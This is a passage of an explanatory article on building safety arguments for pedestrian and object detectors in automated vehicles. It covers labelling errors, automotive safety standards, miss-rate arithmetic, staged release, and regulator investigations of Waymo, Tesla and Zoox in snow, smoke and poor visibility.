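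A second team can check the labels by relabeling a sample without seeing the first team's work. Both teams need the same written rules. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists what such rules should state, including how to treat hidden objects, which areas matter for safety and when a detection counts as a match. Even careful annotators can miss the same people the detector misses. Suppose 100 pedestrians walk along a dark stretch of road, annotators label 90 of them, and the detector finds 85 of those 90 and none of the other ten. The measured miss rate is 5 / 90, or 5.6%, but the true rate is 15%.

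Error rates with confidence intervals, based on enough objects in each condition, support the premise about class limits. The premise can fail if the limits apply to broad classes that hide a group with a high error rate, such as children among pedestrians. The limits may also be unrealistic. Engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) found accuracy requirements hard to quantify and described some requirements for machine-learning components as unachievable. A team under pressure could meet an unrealistic limit by leaving small or hidden pedestrians out of the error rate.

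The last premise needs evidence for as long as the shuttle runs. A software update can raise mAP while lowering recall for buses, so developers have to repeat the per-class tests after every update. The traffic on the route can change too, for example when a rental company introduces a new kind of electric scooter.

### What the standards ask for

Several documents guide developers in building such arguments. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from a system's limitations, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian in glare even though every part works as designed. The standard sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to show that the risk from known hazardous situations is acceptable, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is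 low. Testing a table of conditions addresses the known situations, while long road trials and searches for weak slices can reveal some of the unknown ones. The 2022 edition is still current, and ISO had a working draft of its successor in July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for developers to derive data requirements from the system's safety requirements and operating conditions, considering properties such as completeness, representativeness, correctness and independence between training and test sets. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), work on the safety argument under the specification continues throughout the system's life.

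However, ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply the limits. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves whether a 1% miss rate for pedestrians is low enough.

The third and current edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the effects of biased or incomplete data and of new object types that appear during a vehicle's life. An early draft of the standard required at least false negative and false positive rates as evidence of acceptable perception but did not specify how to test for them, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). Underwriters Laboratories (2020) explained when it published the first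 edition that the standard has no pass or fail criteria. The standard also leaves others to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, says that a company need not publish its safety case, and that the assessor must be independent but may work for the same company. A vehicle can therefore conform to UL 4600 even if the company never publishes its error rates for each class.

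AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, applies the safety-case approach to a single machine-learning component. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), AMLAS emphasizes producing evidence at every step from data collection to deployment. Developers set their own performance requirements and test the model against them on separate data.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a rare public example. It applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and requires data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Data are relevant if every image shows a road within the operating conditions and every pedestrian is of a type that may appear there, so the training data leave out heavy snowfall. That is reasonable for a system that never operates in snow, but such data can't show how the detector behaves if snow starts during a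 trip.

### Checking a dataset against its requirements

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm show how developers might turn ISO/PAS 8800's data properties into checks. One check requires the training and validation sets to contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have annotations. Another requires labelled pedestrians to be at most 70% hidden, so one who is 70.1% hidden fails. A pedestrian also fails if the annotators measured the hidden share wrongly.

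These checks can catch faults in data preparation, but a dataset could pass both without a single night image. The 10,000 images may also contain too few objects of a rare class. If one image in 100 shows a bus, the set has about 100 buses. That can support a miss-rate limit of about 3% at best, and only for all conditions combined. Abbaspour and colleagues have reviewers confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate, but give no calculation.

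The 70% limit could also hide dangerous misses if developers applied it to test data, as similar limits do in pedestrian benchmarks. For example, someone who steps out from behind a parked van is almost completely hidden at first.

As a third check, engineers use their experience to guess likely failures, such as the model mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, and create synthetic scenes to test for them. Abbaspour and colleagues write that adding these scenes to the test set provides objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements. However, the scenes provide this evidence only if the model passes the tests, and the case study reports no model results. The case study therefore supports the premises about data and labels but not the one about error rates.

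### From missed boxes to collisions

Accurate error rates for each class are not enough to predict how often a vehicle will hit someone, because the vehicle's speed affects how many frames the detector has to find a pedestrian in time. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 26 metres to stop if it reacts after half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian first becomes visible at 40 metres and the camera takes ten frames per second, the detector has about ten frames to find them in time. At 30 kilometres per hour, the car needs only about 11 metres to stop, and the detector has about 35 frames.

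Ordinary metrics count a missed object far away the same as one nearby. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection* (2023) therefore uses a confusion matrix that depends on the distance to the object. In an example with one car and one pedestrian, it calculates the probability that the car meets its safety requirements. The results were less pessimistic than those from ordinary metrics.

Tracking software reduces the effect of single misses by linking detections from frame to frame. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in each frame. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing a given pedestrian in ten consecutive frames would be 0.20¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

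But misses with a common cause persist from frame to frame. Suppose instead that 5% of pedestrians wear dark coats against a dark hedge and the detector never finds them, while it misses the others in about 16% of frames. The miss rate per frame is still 20%, but the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames is about 5%, roughly half a million times what it would be if misses were independent. Tracking cannot help with a pedestrian whom the detector never finds, but counting misses per encounter instead of per frame would reveal the problem.

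Other sensors can help if they fail for different reasons. If a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same person in 0.25% of cases. Abbaspour and colleagues note that lidar also performs poorly in fog, heavy rain and heavy snow. Suppose 2% of encounters happen in thick fog, where each sensor misses half of the pedestrians, and each sensor's overall miss rate is still 5%. Both sensors then miss the same person in 0.66% of encounters, even if their misses are independent within fog and within clear weather.

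These assumptions matter because some risks are too low to test directly. Suppose 20 people a day step into the shuttle's path and the operator accepts one dangerous miss in ten years, or one in 73,000 encounters. Showing with 95% confidence that the shuttle meets that limit would take about 219,000 encounters without a dangerous miss, or 30 years on the same route. The safety case therefore has to combine measured error rates with assumptions about tracking, other sensors and braking. Those assumptions are most likely to fail when a common cause affects several parts of the system at once.

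### Releasing a system in stages

Developers can limit the harm from a false premise by releasing the system in stages.

| Stage | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | error rates for each class on the route | later changes to the route |
| Running without control | results from the real cameras and computer | objects that neither the driver nor the detector reacts to |
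| Supervised trials | behaviour of the whole vehicle | failures that the driver prevents by acting early |
| Restricted service | behaviour without a driver in easier conditions | failures in the excluded conditions |
| Monitoring in wider service | rare events and gradual changes | missed objects that cause no visible incident |

When the software runs without controlling the vehicle, a person drives and the software records what it would have done. If the driver brakes for a cyclist the detector didn't report, developers have found a miss. Most missed objects don't require braking, so developers still need to label samples of the footage to estimate recall.

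A restricted service might start in dry daylight at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. If the operator then adds one condition at a time, such as dusk or rain, a rise in errors is easier to explain. But results from one stage cannot prove that the next is safe, because they do not cover the new condition.

Operators should choose the criteria for stopping before the service begins, when there is less pressure to explain away a bad result. Suppose the safety case allows an average of one late detection of a pedestrian per month. A service running at that rate would have four or more in only 2% of months, so the operator could agree to suspend the service after the fourth in any month. If the true rate were five per month, this rule would stop the service in the first month about 73% of the time. A single collision could be a separate reason to stop.

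The count includes only the late detections that someone notices, and a first incident may be one of many. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a robotaxi that partly entered the opposing lane in August 2025. The operator, Zoox, then monitored its driving data for similar events and had identified 62 needless lane crossings by early December. These driving errors were not necessarily detection errors, but a similar search could reveal repeated misses.

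A vehicle can also monitor the conditions around it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a method for a self-parking car. The method uses measurements of light, fog and rain in a network of linked probabilities to update the estimated chance that the pedestrian detector is working correctly and the uncertainty of that estimate.

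The method needs numerical limits for each condition, some of which were learned from simulated drives. Taken literally, one learned rule allows the car to drive faster than 57 kilometres per hour in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2,600 metres, but not when visibility is better. Gaps in the simulated data could produce such a rule, so people need to review learned limits before a vehicle relies on them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes another monitoring method, which depends on the quality of human labels for the operating conditions. It also assumes that a separate monitor keeps the vehicle within those conditions.

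### Waymo's winter tests and Tesla's night hours

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) is the robotaxi company's own account of how it prepares for snow. Its vehicles drove tens of thousands of miles through snow in places such as Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The company also tests them on closed courses, where they can safely lose traction on ice, and simulates rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. After this validation, it sets rules for when vehicles may operate, depending on local conditions.

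This sequence resembles a staged release, but Waymo gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well the detector finds pedestrians in snow. The mileage alone is weak evidence about rare failures, because even 30,000 miles without a serious failure would only support an upper limit of about one per 10,000 miles on the failure rate. Snowy rural roads may also have few pedestrians, so those miles may include few tests of pedestrian detection.

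Tesla restricts its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, by time of day. In early October 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that operating hours had "moved from 10 pm to 11 pm", as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*. Musk said the main concern was running over pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac.

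If that is the reason, Tesla is limiting its service because of one class in one condition. But Tangermann points out that the sun was setting in Austin shortly after 7 pm, so 11 pm was no darker than 10 pm. The extra hour may reflect growing confidence or something unrelated to light, such as traffic. Musk gave no miss rates for pets, or for people in grey coats, who are larger but may contrast just as little with the road.

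Tesla is also expanding its fleet gradually. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the company began commercial service in Austin in September with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and plans to add more vehicles and locations. A small fleet puts fewer people at risk, but rare failures take longer to appear.

### Zoox in heavy smoke

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Nobody was injured. Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its driverless robotaxis on public roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says that the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations, and that it found no other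 such event.

Smoke was a foreseeable condition. The British list of operating conditions from 2020 includes it, and UL uses a fire scene with crowds and emergency crews as an example of what a safety case should consider. Zoox's software already had some ability to detect smoke, so the company seems not to have developed or tested that ability well enough. The published report leaves the field for the cause blank and gives no detection rates for smoke or for people and vehicles inside it.

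The problem goes beyond one company. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US vehicle safety official had just described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Emergency scenes combine unusual objects, crowds and poor visibility, so testing these conditions one at a time could miss failures that arise when they occur together.

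### The US investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

The most detailed public case concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system, which a driver must supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation that began in October 2024 with four crashes and had identified nine by March 2026, one of them fatal. The conditions included glare and substances in the air that reduce visibility, such as dust.

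Tesla's FSD is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tracking cannot correct persistent misses like these. The warning function can fail at the same time as the detector because it depends on the same cameras.

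Tesla judged that an update to this function might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. A company that monitors its system in use can therefore undercount failures even when they end in a crash. Calculating a failure rate would also require the distance that FSD drove in similar visibility.

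NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 to cover about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust, and how many correct and incorrect results came from the functions that recognise poor visibility.

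Tesla's answers were due by August 12, and the company could ask the regulator to keep them confidential. Even complete answers might not give error rates for each class, because the regulator did not ask in its letter for separate detection distances for pedestrians, cyclists and cars. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three other crashes in which one of Tesla's driver assistance systems was reportedly active, but redactions in the federal records also limit what the public can learn about the system's role.
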